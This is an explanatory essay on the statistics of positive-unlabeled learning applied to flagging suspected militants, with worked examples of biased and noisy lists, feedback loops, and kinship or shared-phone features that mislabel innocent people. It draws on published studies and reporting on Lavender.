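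4. Measure how far the features of each list differ from those of the whole set. If fewer than 5% of the artificial lists differ as much as the real one does, reject SCAR.

On seven real datasets, the recommended version of the test raised false alarms no more often than the intended 5%, but its ability to detect bias varied widely. When one feature had a moderate influence on who was labeled, the test detected the bias in every trial on banknote data but in only 24% of trials on breast-cancer records. A stronger influence raised the breast-cancer figure to 74%. Failing to reject SCAR is therefore weak evidence that a list is random. Setting the prevalence too high also often makes the test reject lists that are random.

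The test also depends on finding the members in step 2, which is hard when members and innocent people look alike. In the invented territory, step 2 would add 800 phone-changers to the list because they have the highest scores. The set would then contain 980 phone-changers, and each artificial list would have about 196. The real list has 180, so the test would reject SCAR. This would be correct with uneven detection but wrong with even detection, where the list is a perfect random sample. Since the two worlds produce the same data, no test that uses only the list and the pool can distinguish them.

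### Recent methods for biased lists

Newer methods avoid this problem by using outside information or settling for a more modest result. Kumagai and colleagues require a confidence score for each known case, the probability that a person with those features is a member. Dividing this score by the chance of being listed gives 1/e(x), the weight the method needs. For a phone-changer under uneven detection, that is 2% divided by 1.8%, or 1.11. But the 2% is the number the service wanted to find out. In theory, the ranking will be right even if the scores are inaccurate, as long as they put the known cases in the right order.

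The tests used between 25 and 100 known cases, and members made up 5% to 20% of the training data. On handwritten digits, the new method ranked a random member above a random non-member 89.8% of the time. The best method that assumes SCAR and uses no confidence scores did so 88.3% of the time, and a simple classifier that treated the pool as non-members did so 85.8% of the time. On diabetes records, the simple classifier did as well as the new method, at about 73.5%. The confidence scores came from a classifier trained on 10,000 records with true labels, which a service with 200 names does not have. With scores from human annotators, the method did no better on one of two image sets than a version that ignored the scores.

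*PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) estimates propensities with a neural network and rescales the weights to add up to one, so the error cancels out if every propensity is too low by the same factor. The correction raised the accuracy of four existing methods by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points on digits with artificially introduced bias. On images from Alzheimer's patients, where nobody knows the true propensities, the gain was between 0.2 and 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues also found that the benefit shrinks when the bias is extreme, because some kinds of member then have hardly any known cases.

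A simpler approach splits the pool into two clusters and treats the one that attracts more of the known cases as members. In *A proposal for PU classification under Non-SCAR using clustering and logistic model*, Furmańczyk and Paczutkowski (2026) compared it with a classifier that treats the pool as non-members, using 12 datasets with biased labels. Clustering classified 71% of records correctly on average, against 64% for the other classifier, but it ranked a member above a non-member slightly less often, 73% of the time against 77%. Their sequel, *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026), added artificial members to the training data, which improved the clustering method's ranking in 69% of experiments, but the other classifier remained competitive. Members were the majority in all 12 of the original datasets, so the results are of little use for judging a search for one person in a thousand.

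### When flags feed the list

A scoring system in use changes its own training data. Investigators check the people it flags, as they did with some of the Greek firms. They add the members they find to the list, and the next version is trained on that list.

Suppose the invented territory has two districts, North and South, each with 500,000 adults and 500 members. By chance, the list begins with 120 members from North and 80 from South. The service sends all its investigators to the district with the higher score, and every year they find 50 more members there.

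| | North on the list | South on the list | North's share of the list | Hidden in North | Hidden in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 120 | 80 | 60% | 380 | 420 |
| After 1 year | 170 | 80 | 68% | 330 | 420 |
| After 2 years | 220 | 80 | 73% | 280 | 420 |
| After 4 years | 320 | 80 | 80% | 180 | 420 |

After four years, the classifier scores people in North four times as high as people in South, although 70% of the hidden members are in South. Every name on the list is correct, and each year's arrests seem to confirm the ranking. Researchers who study predictive policing call this a runaway feedback loop. Dividing the investigators in proportion to the list would prevent the runaway, but they would find about 30 members in North and 20 in South each year, so the original imbalance would barely change.

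The loop persists because the service learns the status only of people it has chosen to check, which statisticians call the problem of *selective labels*. PU learning makes this worse by discarding the negative results. A service that recorded the people it cleared could find out whether detection is even with fairly little effort, by checking 1,000 unlisted phone-changers chosen at random. It would expect to find 73 members if detection is even and 2 if it is uneven.

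The service would have to check far more people to measure directly how many members are hidden among everyone else. In a random sample of 10,000 of those people, it would expect to find about 8 members if detection was uneven and about 1 if it was even. Either way, it would investigate more than 9,900 innocent people whom it had no reason to suspect.

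## When some known cases are wrong and the number of hidden ones is unknown

So far, we have assumed that every name on the known list belongs there. Standard PU learning makes the same assumption. In Bekker and Davis's framework, a labeled person is a member with probability 1. Real lists contain *noisy positives*, people who are on the list but don't belong there, perhaps because an informer was settling a score or an analyst confused two men with the same name. *List purity*, written β, is the share of names on the list that belong there.

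A service looking for a rare group can keep its list pure only if it wrongly lists a very small fraction of innocent people. Suppose that 160 of the 200 names on the list in the invented territory are members and 40 are innocent people, which gives a purity of 80%. The territory has 999,000 innocent adults, so the service has wrongly listed only about one in 25,000 of them. If it wrongly listed one in 1,000, the list would contain 160 members and 999 innocent people, and its purity would be 14%.

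### Two mixtures of the same groups

Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, treat the pool and the list as two mixtures of members and innocent people:

f = α·f₁ + (1 − α)·f₀

g = β·f₁ + (1 − β)·f₀

For a given set of features, f₁ is the share of members who have it, and f₀ is the share of innocent people who do. The share of everyone in the pool who has it is f, and the share of people on the list who have it is g. Here the pool represents the whole population, so α is the prevalence.

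Both equations contain the same f₁ and f₀. Like SCAR, the model therefore assumes that the members on the list are a random sample of all members. It also assumes that the innocent people on the list are a random sample of all innocent people.

The probability of membership follows from r = g/f, which the service can measure. This ratio is how many times more common a set of features is on the list than in the population.

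1. Multiply the second equation by (1 − α), multiply the first by (1 − β), and subtract. The f₀ terms cancel, leaving (β − α)·f₁ = (1 − α)·g − (1 − β)·f.
2. Among people with these features, the share who are members is α·f₁/f.
3. Substituting the first result into the second gives

Pr(y=1|x) = [α(1 − α)/(β − α)] · [r − (1 − β)/(1 − α)]

As long as members are more common on the list than in the population, the probability rises steadily with r, so the ranking is right even if a fifth of the list is wrong.

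Wrong names on the list distort the probabilities more. In the territory with even detection, 9% of the 10,000 phone-changers are members, compared with 0.01% of everyone else. A list that included 40 random innocents would contain about 144 phone-changers and 56 other people, so r would be about 72 for phone-changers and 0.28 for the rest. An analyst who knows the prevalence but believes everyone on the list is a member would multiply each r by 0.1% and get 7.2% for phone-changers, which is too low, and 0.028% for everyone else, which is nearly three times too high. With β set to 80%, the formula gives the correct 9% and 0.01%.

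### Many answers fit the same data

The analyst usually knows neither α nor β and can't determine them from the data. The problem is like having two cans of gray paint, one darker than the other, and not knowing whether they were mixed from black and white or from charcoal and silver. Nobody can work out the proportions without knowing the ingredients, and the analyst has no sample made up only of members or only of innocents.

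The original list in the territory had 180 phone-changers and 20 other people, so r is 90 for phone-changers and about 0.1 for everyone else. All of these worlds fit it exactly:

| Members in the territory | Innocent people on the list | Probability for a phone-changer | Probability for anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 47% | 0.03% |
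| 10,000 | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| 11,111 | 0 | 100% | 0.11% |

Given the data, there can be at most 11,111 members, and at most about 20 people on the list can be innocent. Within those limits, neither the prevalence nor the purity is identifiable, as Jain and colleagues prove for the general case.

To get a single answer, they assume *mutual irreducibility*, a condition they credit to Scott, Blanchard and Handy (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*. It requires that the distribution of features among members is not a mixture containing the distribution among innocent people, and vice versa. When there are only a few possible sets of features, this means that at least one occurs only among members and at least one only among innocent people. In the paint example, it means assuming that the ingredients differ in color as much as the two cans allow.

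The calculation takes three steps:

1. Divide 1 by the largest r. The result, α⁺, is the largest share of the population that could have the same mix of features as the list.
2. Take the smallest r. This is β⁺, the largest share of the list that could have the same mix of features as the population.
3. The estimated prevalence is α* = α⁺(1 − β⁺)/(1 − α⁺β⁺), and the estimated purity is β* = (1 − β⁺)/(1 − α⁺β⁺).

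For the territory, this gives a prevalence of 1% and a purity of 90%, the fourth row of the table. It counts all 10,000 phone-changers as members and the 20 other names as mistakes. If the first row is correct, the prevalence estimate is ten times too high and 20 real members are wrongly cleared.

Jain and colleagues prove that any list and pool their model can describe can also be described in a way that satisfies mutual irreducibility. They count this in the condition's favor, since it yields a unique answer without excluding any data. It also means that no amount of data could show that the condition is false. Mutual irreducibility is a convention for choosing among the rows, and whether the chosen row is true depends on whether some recorded feature really belongs only to members.

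Often no combination of recorded traits identifies a positive case with certainty. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) describes a company that wants to know what share of a population will buy its product. It has data on past buyers, but no combination of age, income and address makes a purchase certain. Methods that assume such a combination exists will overestimate the share of buyers, however much data they have. They will likewise overestimate the share of militants if a service's records contain nothing that only a militant would do.

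Zhu and colleagues offer a correction, but it requires knowing the highest probability of membership that any set of features can give, which is what the service set out to discover. If the list is pure, the usual method puts the prevalence in the territory at 1 divided by 90, or 1.11%. If the service also knew that the highest probability was 9%, it could multiply 1.11% by 9% to get the correct 0.1%.

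### How far off the estimates are

Many researchers avoid the problem by assuming that the prevalence is known. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) still does so in deriving its method, though it notes that the prevalence can be estimated. Readers can check how well existing estimators have performed, because their inventors tested them on datasets with known labels.

Jain and colleagues first train a classifier to tell the list from the pool, then work only with its scores. They prove that an ideal score of this kind preserves α* and β*, so they don't have to compare dozens of features at once. They then use an earlier algorithm, AlphaMax, to estimate how much of the pool could look like the list, and run it again with the two swapped to estimate how much of the list could look like the pool. They also tried a version that fits two bell curves to the scores.

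They tested the methods on 12 public datasets, 50 times each, with lists that were 100%, 95% or 75% pure. These are the average errors across the datasets, in percentage points of prevalence:

| Method | Pure list | 75% pure list |
|---|---|---|
| Elkan and Noto's estimator | 15 | 40 |
| AlphaMax, run once on the assumption that the list is pure | 5 | 13 |
| AlphaMax, run in both directions | 5 | 9 |
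| Two bell curves | 11 | 13 |

Allowing for mistakes on the list clearly helps. On bank records where about 10% of people were members, Elkan and Noto's estimator was off by 24 points with a pure list and 44 points with a 75% pure one, while the two-way method was off by about 4 points in both cases. The two-way method did worst on wine data, where the list and the pool were hard to tell apart, missing a true figure of 61% by 35 points. In all these tests, the wrong entries on the list were chosen at random from the non-members, as the model assumes.

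Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, assume a pure list and concentrate on the highest scores. Their method looks for a threshold that many known cases exceed and few people in the pool do, then divides the share of the pool above it by the share of known cases above it. If only members score that high, the result is the prevalence. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), which uses this estimator, also gives the formula for what happens when innocent people score that high too:

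estimate = α + (1 − α) · (share of innocents above the threshold)/(share of members above it)

In the territory, 1% of the population and 90% of the known cases are phone-changers, so the estimate is again 1.11%. Real members account for only 0.1 percentage points of that. The rest comes from the 9,100 innocent people who change phones as often as members do.

The published errors of these methods are large compared with a prevalence of 0.1%:

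| Tests | True share of members | Average errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, AlphaMax in both directions | 9% to 61% | 0.4 to 35 |
| Garg and colleagues, estimator and classifier improved in turns | 50% | 0.3 to 23 |
| Zhu and colleagues, four existing methods | 10% to 75% | 3 to 24 |
| Zhu and colleagues, the same methods with their correction | 10% to 75% | 1 to 17 |

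An error of 0.3 percentage points is excellent when half the population are members. In the territory, the same error would amount to 3,000 people, three times the size of the group. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an estimator may make smaller absolute errors when the group is small, and none of these tests shows how it would do when members are only 0.1% of the population.

The nearest evidence comes from *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (Kumar and Lambert, 2023), which notes that few PU algorithms have been assessed on groups of 5% or less and tests groups as small as 1%. At 1%, an established estimator, DEDPUL, returned 2% or more on every dataset, at least double the true figure. Kumar and Lambert's own method for random lists came much closer, but it too overestimated by a larger proportion as the group got smaller. If the list of known cases is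 assumed to contain no errors, an estimate that is double the true figure also doubles everyone's calculated probability of belonging to the group.

Garg and colleagues also prove a limit on how much chance alone can distort their estimate. Suppose some threshold separated the members perfectly from everyone else. With 200 known cases and a pool of a million people, the estimate would be within about 0.16 percentage points of the truth with at least 95% probability. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the typical error would be much smaller. Still, 0.16% of a million people is 1,600, so the guarantee alone could not rule out an estimate of zero.

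*Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) proves that, under SCAR, the errors of its prevalence estimate follow a bell curve in large samples, which is the usual basis for a margin of error. Such a margin accounts for random sampling error, but not for the possibility that the list is wrong in a way the model leaves out.

### Mistakes that resemble one another

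Suppose the 40 innocent people on the list all work in civil defence, as firefighters and rescuers, and the territory has 400 such workers. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all 1,000 members share one set of features, such as calling certain numbers at certain hours, that the 400 workers share a different set, and that nobody else has either set.

| | People | On the list | Share of population | Share of list | r |
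|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 160 | 0.1% | 80% | 800 |
| Civil-defence workers | 400 | 40 | 0.04% | 20% | 500 |
| Everyone else | 998,600 | 0 | 99.86% | 0% | 0 |

The true prevalence is 0.1% and the true purity is 80%. The standard calculation goes as follows:

1. The largest r is 800, so α⁺ is 1/800, or 0.125%.
2. The smallest r is 0, so β⁺ is 0.
3. With β⁺ at 0, the estimated prevalence α* is simply 0.125%, or 1,250 members, and the estimated purity β* is 100%.
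4. With β at 100%, the formula for an individual's probability shrinks to α·r, which here is r/800. It gives members 100%, civil-defence workers 500/800 = 62.5%, and everyone else 0%.

So the list appears to be perfectly pure, and the group appears to have 250 extra members. That is 62.5% of the 400 civil-defence workers, which gives each innocent worker an apparent 62.5% probability of belonging to the group.

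The service has listed 16% of the people who have the members' features and 10% of those who have the workers' features. The method assumes that everyone in the most heavily listed group is a member, so it takes 16% as the label frequency. It then gets its result by dividing the workers' 10% by 16%, as Elkan and Noto would.

Had the 40 mistakes been random, the same calculation would have got everything right:

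| | 40 random innocents | 40 civil-defence workers |
|---|---|---|
| r for members | 800 | 800 |
| r for civil-defence workers | 0.2 | 500 |
| r for everyone else | 0.2 | 0 |
| Estimated purity | 80% | 100% |
| Estimated number of members | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Probability for each civil-defence worker | 0% | 62.5% |

Random mistakes put a few shopkeepers, students and pensioners on the list, and the method uses their number to work out how many mistakes there are. When the same number of mistakes all come from one occupation, the list lacks this mix of people, and the method finds no sign of error.

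Giving the program the correct prevalence (0.1%) and purity (80%) would not help. The formula would still give each worker a probability of 62.5%, and it would give everyone else −0.025%. A negative probability is at least a warning that the model doesn't fit. It arises because the formula assumes the 40 mistakes are spread over all 999,000 innocent people, but they all fall within a group of 400.

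A service that flagged everyone above 50% would flag all 1,000 members and all 400 workers. The program's probabilities put the expected number of innocent people among these 1,400 at 150, but the real number is 400. The error falls entirely on one occupation, so a worker shouldn't be reassured that the program is right about most people it flags.

Checking the estimated size of the group against an outside figure might not reveal the problem either. If the territory had only 200 civil-defence workers and 40 were on the list, their r would be 1,000, higher than the members' 800. The estimated prevalence would then be 0.1%, which is exactly right. But the program would give every worker a probability of 100% and every member 80%, so the ranking would now be wrong too.

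Methods that correct for a biased list can make these mistakes worse. Kumar and Lambert's PULSNAR divides the known cases into clusters, estimates how many people in the pool belong to each, and adds up the estimates. This is sensible if the clusters are different types of member whom the service finds at different rates, but it assumes, as Kumar and Lambert state, that the list has no mistakes. If the 160 members were in one cluster and the 40 workers in another, the method would estimate 1,000 members of the first type and 400 of the second, and so count every civil-defence worker as certain to be a member.

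That answer would be correct in a territory where the civil-defence service really was a wing of the armed group. The 200 names on the list and the million records in the population would be the same there, so we can't tell from the data whether the 40 firefighters are innocent or members of the group.

### Broad and shifting definitions

Even a careful analyst can make mistakes of this kind if the people who draw up the list use a broader definition of membership than the people who act on the scores. An armed group that governs a territory may employ teachers, clerks and firefighters as well as fighters. One analyst may list everyone on its payroll, while another lists only those who carry weapons. Lavender's training data reportedly included civil-defence workers.

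A broad definition adds people to the list because they have something in common. Payroll employees share an employer, and probably also working hours, meeting places and colleagues they telephone. Classifiers use these sorts of features, so the people added are nothing like the random sample of innocents that Jain and colleagues' model requires.

If analysts applied the broad definition consistently, the program would correctly estimate the chance that someone is on the payroll. The danger would be that a commander might read this as the chance that the person is a fighter. When analysts apply the definition inconsistently, as with 40 workers out of 400, the 62.5% score doesn't match either definition and has no clear meaning as a probability.

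Definitions also change over time, and old names tend to stay on the list. Suppose the service once listed anyone who attended the group's rallies, but dropped that rule years ago. Of the 200 names now on the list, 80 were added under the old rule and the other 120 are fighters. If 2,000 innocent people in the territory attended rallies and have features in common, their r is 200, while the r of the 1,000 fighters is 600. The standard calculation then estimates that the group has 1,667 members and gives each rally-goer a 33% probability of being one.

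The group can change even if its definition doesn't. Kumar and Lambert give the example of spam, where messages that people labeled some time ago may differ from today's because spammers adapt to the filters. Similarly, a list of militants that took ten years to compile includes men who have since left and describes habits that current members may have abandoned. Someone who resembles those former members may get a high score, even though the resemblance is now very weak evidence of membership.

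With more data of the same kind, the estimate becomes more precise but converges on 62.5%, when the true probability is zero. With 200 names, the number of civil-defence workers on the list would vary by chance, so the estimated probability for each worker would typically fall between 52% and 74%. If the territory and the list were both a hundred times as large, it would typically fall between 61% and 64%.

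A little information from outside the list would help far more. The service could pick ten civil-defence workers at random and check whether each belongs to the armed group. If 62.5% of these workers really were members, the chance of finding none among the ten would be about one in 18,000. But this check works only if the investigators use the narrow definition of membership, because investigators who count anyone on the payroll would confirm all ten.

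## Kinship, contacts and shared phones as evidence

Most of the features in the earlier examples describe one person at a time. *Relational features* describe a person's links to others, above all to known cases. They figure prominently in a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Israel's signals-intelligence unit, which outlines a "target machine" that would find potential targets by collecting and analyzing their social connections. As Human Rights Watch describes the book, these things could make a person more suspect:

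- social connections or associations
- belonging to a chat group with someone the military already links to a militant group
- repeatedly changing phones or addresses

Human Rights Watch considers the target machine very similar to Lavender, but cautions that nobody without access to Lavender can fully know what data it uses. The overlapping list in press reports, which Emelie Andersin summarizes in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), includes communication patterns, names and nicknames, and the use of devices previously associated with militants.

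### From records to a graph

A phone network records numbers and devices, so investigators must first link these to people. In *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026), which tests language models as investigators in a simulated American city, handset records show when a line moves to a new device. Subscriber records link a phone number, a SIM card and a handset's serial number to a named account holder, but the account holder may not be the person who makes the calls.

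Next, the program decides which records belong to the same person. *Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (Liu, 2025) describes how a large payment platform does this by merging accounts that share a phone number, bank card, email address or national ID. The merging is transitive, so if A shares a phone number with B, and B shares a bank card with C, all three become one entity, even if A and C share no identifier. This reduced 25 million accounts to 7.7 million entities, the largest of which contained 847 accounts. Liu acknowledges that the method can go wrong when family members share a phone number.

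The program then builds a graph, a network of people and the links between them. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) defines two people as linked if they share at least one attribute, such as a device or an address. Other graphs use calls, payments or kinship. The program can then count the known cases linked to a person, or the number of steps to the nearest one.

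Distance from a known case quickly stops being informative. Suppose each of the 200 known cases in the invented territory has 50 contacts, and nobody's contacts overlap. Then 10,000 people are one step from a known case. If each of them has 50 further contacts, another 500,000 people, half the adults in the territory, are two steps away.

### Spreading a score along the links

A more refined method lets suspicion flow outward from the known cases. Fraud researchers call the results "guilt-by-association" features, a term that *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (2025) applies to PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine. *Factorized Graph Representations for Semi-Supervised Learning from Sparse Data* (2020) gives the formula for a close relative of PageRank, the random walk with restart. In slightly different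 notation, it is

v ← (1 − t)·u + t·W·v

Here *v* is the list of everyone's scores. The starting scores, *u*, add up to 1, with an equal share for each known case and zero for everyone else. *W* divides each person's current score equally among their contacts, and *t* is the weight given to the scores people receive this way. The program repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing.

Suppose there is one known case, who has two contacts, his brother and a shopkeeper. The brother's only other contact is his wife. With *t* at 0.5, the scores settle at these values:

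| | Starting score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Known case | 1 | 0.62 |
| Brother | 0 | 0.18 |
| Shopkeeper | 0 | 0.16 |
| Brother's wife | 0 | 0.04 |

These numbers are not probabilities of membership. The wife has a score although she has never been in touch with the known case. The shopkeeper scores nearly as high as the brother because this simple formula gives buying bread and growing up together the same weight. A better graph would weight them differently. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) makes this point about fraud, where a shared device is a stronger sign of collusion than a single transaction.

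The known case's own score contains some double counting. He gets 0.5 from being on the list and the other 0.12 from his contacts, who have scores only because of him.

The method relies on *homophily*, the tendency of similar people to be linked. Where members and innocent people mix freely, scores spread from one group to the other. *A Note on Reinforcement Learning to Develop Self-defined Agents' Behavior* (2026) lists this among the known shortcomings of such algorithms, which misclassify people when spurious links join the two groups. People with many contacts are especially at risk. If a whole district phones the same pharmacist, the pharmacist's score will rise a little for every known case who lives there.

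### Recruitment through family and friends

Personal ties matter in recruitment. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) cites research by Marc Sageman on 174 terrorists, 75% of whom already knew someone in a jihadist group. It also cites Agnès Pavlowsky's account of Hamas, in which an elder sibling may persuade the others, and sometimes the whole family, to join. Hafez (2016), in *The Ties That Bind*, explains that recruiters favor relatives because relatives already trust each other and a recruit who goes to the police betrays his own family. When security services watch mosques and charities, recruiters rely on families even more.

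Hafez collects several estimates of how many militants have family ties to other militants:

| Group | Number studied | Share with family ties |
|---|---|---|
| Western foreign fighters | 474 | about 33% |
| German foreign fighters who traveled with relatives | 378 | 18% |
| Sageman's earlier sample of jihadis | 172 | 14% |
| Italian left-wing militants, 1970s and 1980s | 1,214 | 25% |

The studies define family ties differently, so the differences between the rows may mean little. The figures also give the share of militants who have militant relatives, while scoring relatives requires the share of militants' relatives who are militants.

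The two shares can differ greatly. Suppose each member in the territory has ten adult relatives, and each relative has a 2% chance of being a member, independently of the others. About 18% of members would then have at least one relative in the group, the same as the German figure, although 98% of members' relatives are not members. A 2% chance is already twenty times the prevalence of 0.1%. If the 200 known cases have 2,000 adult relatives who are not on the list, 40 of those relatives would be members and 1,960 would not.

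Kinship can be much stronger evidence than that. *Rotten trees, bad apples?* (van Wieringen, 2025) uses aggregate data from the Dutch intelligence service AIVD, which knew of about 500 jihadists in the Netherlands. The 364 who were parents had 665 children, and the AIVD regarded 29 of those children (4%) as jihadists. Most of the children were minors, but among the 114 who were adults, the AIVD regarded 28 (25%) as jihadists, which is thousands of times the rate in the Dutch population.

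Even so, three-quarters of the adult children were not known jihadists, and the 25% may be too high because a service already watching a parent is more likely to notice the child. The AIVD counts people who adhere to an ideology, and van Wieringen notes that only a very small proportion of them prepare or commit a terrorist offense. In some families the child may have radicalized the parent.

Court records depend less on whom an intelligence service chooses to watch. In *Sexual offending runs in families*, Långström, Babchishin and colleagues (2015) used Swedish registers covering 21,566 men convicted of sexual offenses between 1973 and 2009. A convicted man's full brother had about five times the usual odds of such a conviction, and a paternal half-brother had about twice the usual odds. About 0.5% of Swedish men aged 30 to 45 had such a conviction, so a full brother's chance would be about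 2.5%. Långström and colleagues rightly call this strong familial clustering, but more than 97% of full brothers would still have no such conviction.

Other features can help distinguish suspects from their siblings. *How unique are terrorist suspects?* (2022) compared Dutch terrorist suspects with their siblings and with people suspected of other crimes. The terrorist suspects had more in common with the other suspects than with their siblings, who were more often married, had a higher socioeconomic status and were less likely to have been suspects before. A program can lower a sibling's score if it combines kinship with such features, but not if it only spreads scores along family links.

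### Lists built by following contacts

Investigators often find new members by looking into the contacts of members they already know. The list of known members is therefore biased toward people with ties to one another, and relational features measure those ties.

Suppose 200 of the territory's 1,000 members have a known case among their contacts, and so do 9,990 innocent people. By following contacts, the service has listed 120 of these 200 members, but only 80 of the other 800. Because a fifth of all members are listed, a program that assumes SCAR treats the 120 as a fifth of the members with such a contact and estimates that there are 600. It therefore gives an unlisted person with such a contact a 4.8% chance of membership. The true figure is 80 out of 10,070, or 0.8%.

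Investigating more contacts would then start a feedback loop like the one between North and South, and contact with a known case would look like even stronger evidence.

### What shared devices reveal about fraud

Fraud detection offers the best measurements of how useful links are as evidence, because companies can investigate accounts and check whether they were right. In *Uncovering Insurance Fraud Conspiracy with Network Learning*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied insurance that pays return postage for customers of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where organized groups were making false claims. An older system had marked some accounts as high risk, but the rest merely had no observable risk, so this was a PU problem.

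Liang and colleagues built a graph linking accounts to the devices that had logged in to them. They compared methods by F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that is high only if precision and recall are both high. A conventional classifier without the graph scored 0.547. Adding a summary of each account's position in the graph lowered the score to 0.535, while a neural network that combined the features of neighboring accounts scored 0.623. These scores measure agreement with the older system's labels. An insurance professional who checks 300 flagged accounts each month provides better evidence. By that check, precision was above 80%, and the new system covered 44% more suspicious accounts than the old one.

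*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) planted a fraud ring in simulated payment data. A model without graph features caught 30 of the ring's 39 test transactions, and a model with them caught all 39. Recall on ordinary fraud fell from 89.2% without graph features to 88.4% with them. The test was fairly easy, since transactions from the same ring could appear in both the training and the test data.

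Membership of a chat group, one of the features in Sariel's book, also appears in a fraud study. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *PromoGuardian*, examined customers of the Chinese platform Meituan who abused its discounts and cashback offers. For each type of link, they measured how much of a group's total link strength stayed inside the group:

| Type of link | Groups of normal users | Groups of fraudsters |
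|---|---|---|
| Same promotion | 32% | 89% |
| Same chat group | 77% | 92% |
| Same shop | 85% | 90% |

Using the same promotion together separated the groups well. Sharing a chat group was far less distinctive, because normal users also share chats with people like themselves. In the territory, a neighborhood chat about water deliveries might have 500 members, including one known case, and the other 499 would all have the suspicious feature.

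These successes don't transfer easily to a search for militants. An organized fraudster often needs the shared device or promotion to commit the fraud, so the link is part of the offense. But two brothers may share a phone because their family has only one.

### Whose phone is it?

In many places, a phone number does not identify one person. *Heterogeneous Mobile Phone Ownership and Usage Patterns in Kenya*, published in 2012, found that 85% of people surveyed used a mobile phone but only about 44% owned one. In Punjab, India, *Access to and Use of Mobile Phone by Postpartum, Married Women* found that 53 of 102 women had to share the phone they used, typically with a sister-in-law or mother-in-law. In southern Malawi, *Factors associated with mobile phone ownership* found that 58% of owners did not share their phones. The rest shared with a median of three people, and one shared with 30.

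People's reports of owning a phone can be unreliable too. In *Reliability of Self-Reported Mobile Phone Ownership in Rural North-Central Nigeria*, researchers called the numbers people had given as their own. The person who had claimed the number answered only a third of the time. Another 35% of calls did not connect, perhaps because of wrong numbers or flat batteries. When someone else answered, they nearly always knew the supposed owner.

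If four people share a phone, a program that treats the phone as one person combines all their calls. If one of them calls a known case, the program links the account holder to that case. The combined record may also show calls at more unusual hours, and to more contacts, than any one user's record would.

Phone numbers also change hands or fall out of use. *Mobile Phone Access and Implications for Digital Health Interventions* reports that 43% of surveyed young people in Zimbabwe with access to a phone had used more than one number in the past year. In the hills of Nepal, by contrast, *Exploring the Use of Mobile Health* found that sharing was uncommon and that most participants had never changed their SIM card.

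A score attached to a handset passes to the next owner. The 200 known cases in the territory change phones four times a year on average, so they discard 800 handsets a year. If half of these go to innocent people, within two years 800 innocent people, as many as there are hidden members, will have received a phone that a known case once used.

Fraud systems have two partial remedies. Liu's remedy reduces the weight of a link by 1% a day, so a shared device counts about half as much after ten weeks. The system in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) counts both the fraudulent and the legitimate transactions made from each type of device, so one bad transaction among hundreds of good ones need not make that type look suspicious. A security service can easily copy the first remedy, but the second requires records of confirmed innocent use, which PU learning by definition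 lacks.

### Changing phones in peacetime and in war

In peacetime, frequent phone changes may be a sign that someone is hiding. If detection is even, 900 (9%) of the 10,000 people in the territory who change phones frequently are members.

Suppose a war then begins, and people lose phones in the rubble, sell them for food, or switch to whichever network still works. If 30% of the other 990,000 adults now also change phones often, there are 307,000 phone-changers, about 930 of them members, and the chance that any one of them is a member falls to 0.3%. A program trained before the war would still give each of them a 9% chance, which implies more than 27,000 members in a group that has 1,000.

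Human Rights Watch makes a similar point about Gaza, warning that a phone is not a reliable proxy for a person because people in conflict zones may change numbers or devices in an emergency. That is a judgment about war in general, not a measurement of how often people in Gaza changed phones. Addresses changed because, on October 13, 2023, the Israeli military ordered all residents of northern Gaza, more than one million people, to leave within 24 hours. Anyone who obeyed moved at least once, and many later had to move again.

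Retraining on wartime data would reduce the problem, since the new data would show that phone changes had become common throughout the pool. But if the list of known cases were old, the data on most of them would still reflect their peacetime habits.

### When one error covers a household

Relatives share addresses, phones, contacts and often a surname, so a program that wrongly flags one of them is likely to flag the others too. Suppose a program wrongly flags 10% of 1,000 innocent people who live in 200 households of five. If the errors were independent, the chance of it flagging everyone in a given household would be one in 100,000. If the score depended entirely on what the household shares, the chance would be one in ten, and the program would flag about 20 entire households.

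The expected number of errors is 100 either way, but the actual number would typically differ from 100 by about 21 if errors came in fives, compared with about 9 if they were independent. Långström and colleagues allowed for such dependence by grouping men from the same family when they calculated their margins of error.

Four brothers may all get high scores because of one phone they share. An analyst can easily mistake those scores for four separate pieces of evidence that the family belongs to the group.

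### When many weak signals make a strong one

Features that are weak evidence separately can be strong evidence together, so analysts have good reason to collect them. A feature's *likelihood ratio* is how many times more common it is among members than among innocent people. If features are independent, each one multiplies the odds of membership by its likelihood ratio. Ten such features, each twice as common among members, multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises a 0.1% probability of membership to 51%.

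Li and colleagues provide some evidence for combining links. In the Meituan data, 75% of fraudsters' transactions involved more than two types of link to another user, while 61% of normal users' transactions involved only one. Their system, which combined eight types of link, reached a precision of 93%.

The calculation holds only if the features are independent within each group. Among innocent people, knowing that someone has one feature must not make the others more likely, and the same must be true among members. Contact features usually fail this test. Consider three of them:

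- The person has phoned a known case.
- The person is in a chat group with a known case.
- A known case has the person's number saved.

Suppose each applies to 20% of members and 1% of innocent people, so each has a likelihood ratio of 20. What all three together are worth depends on how much they overlap:

| Overlap between the features | Members with all three | Innocent people with all three | Probability of membership |
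|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Partial, and greater among members | 128 | 1,598 | 7% |
| Complete | 200 | 9,990 | 2% |

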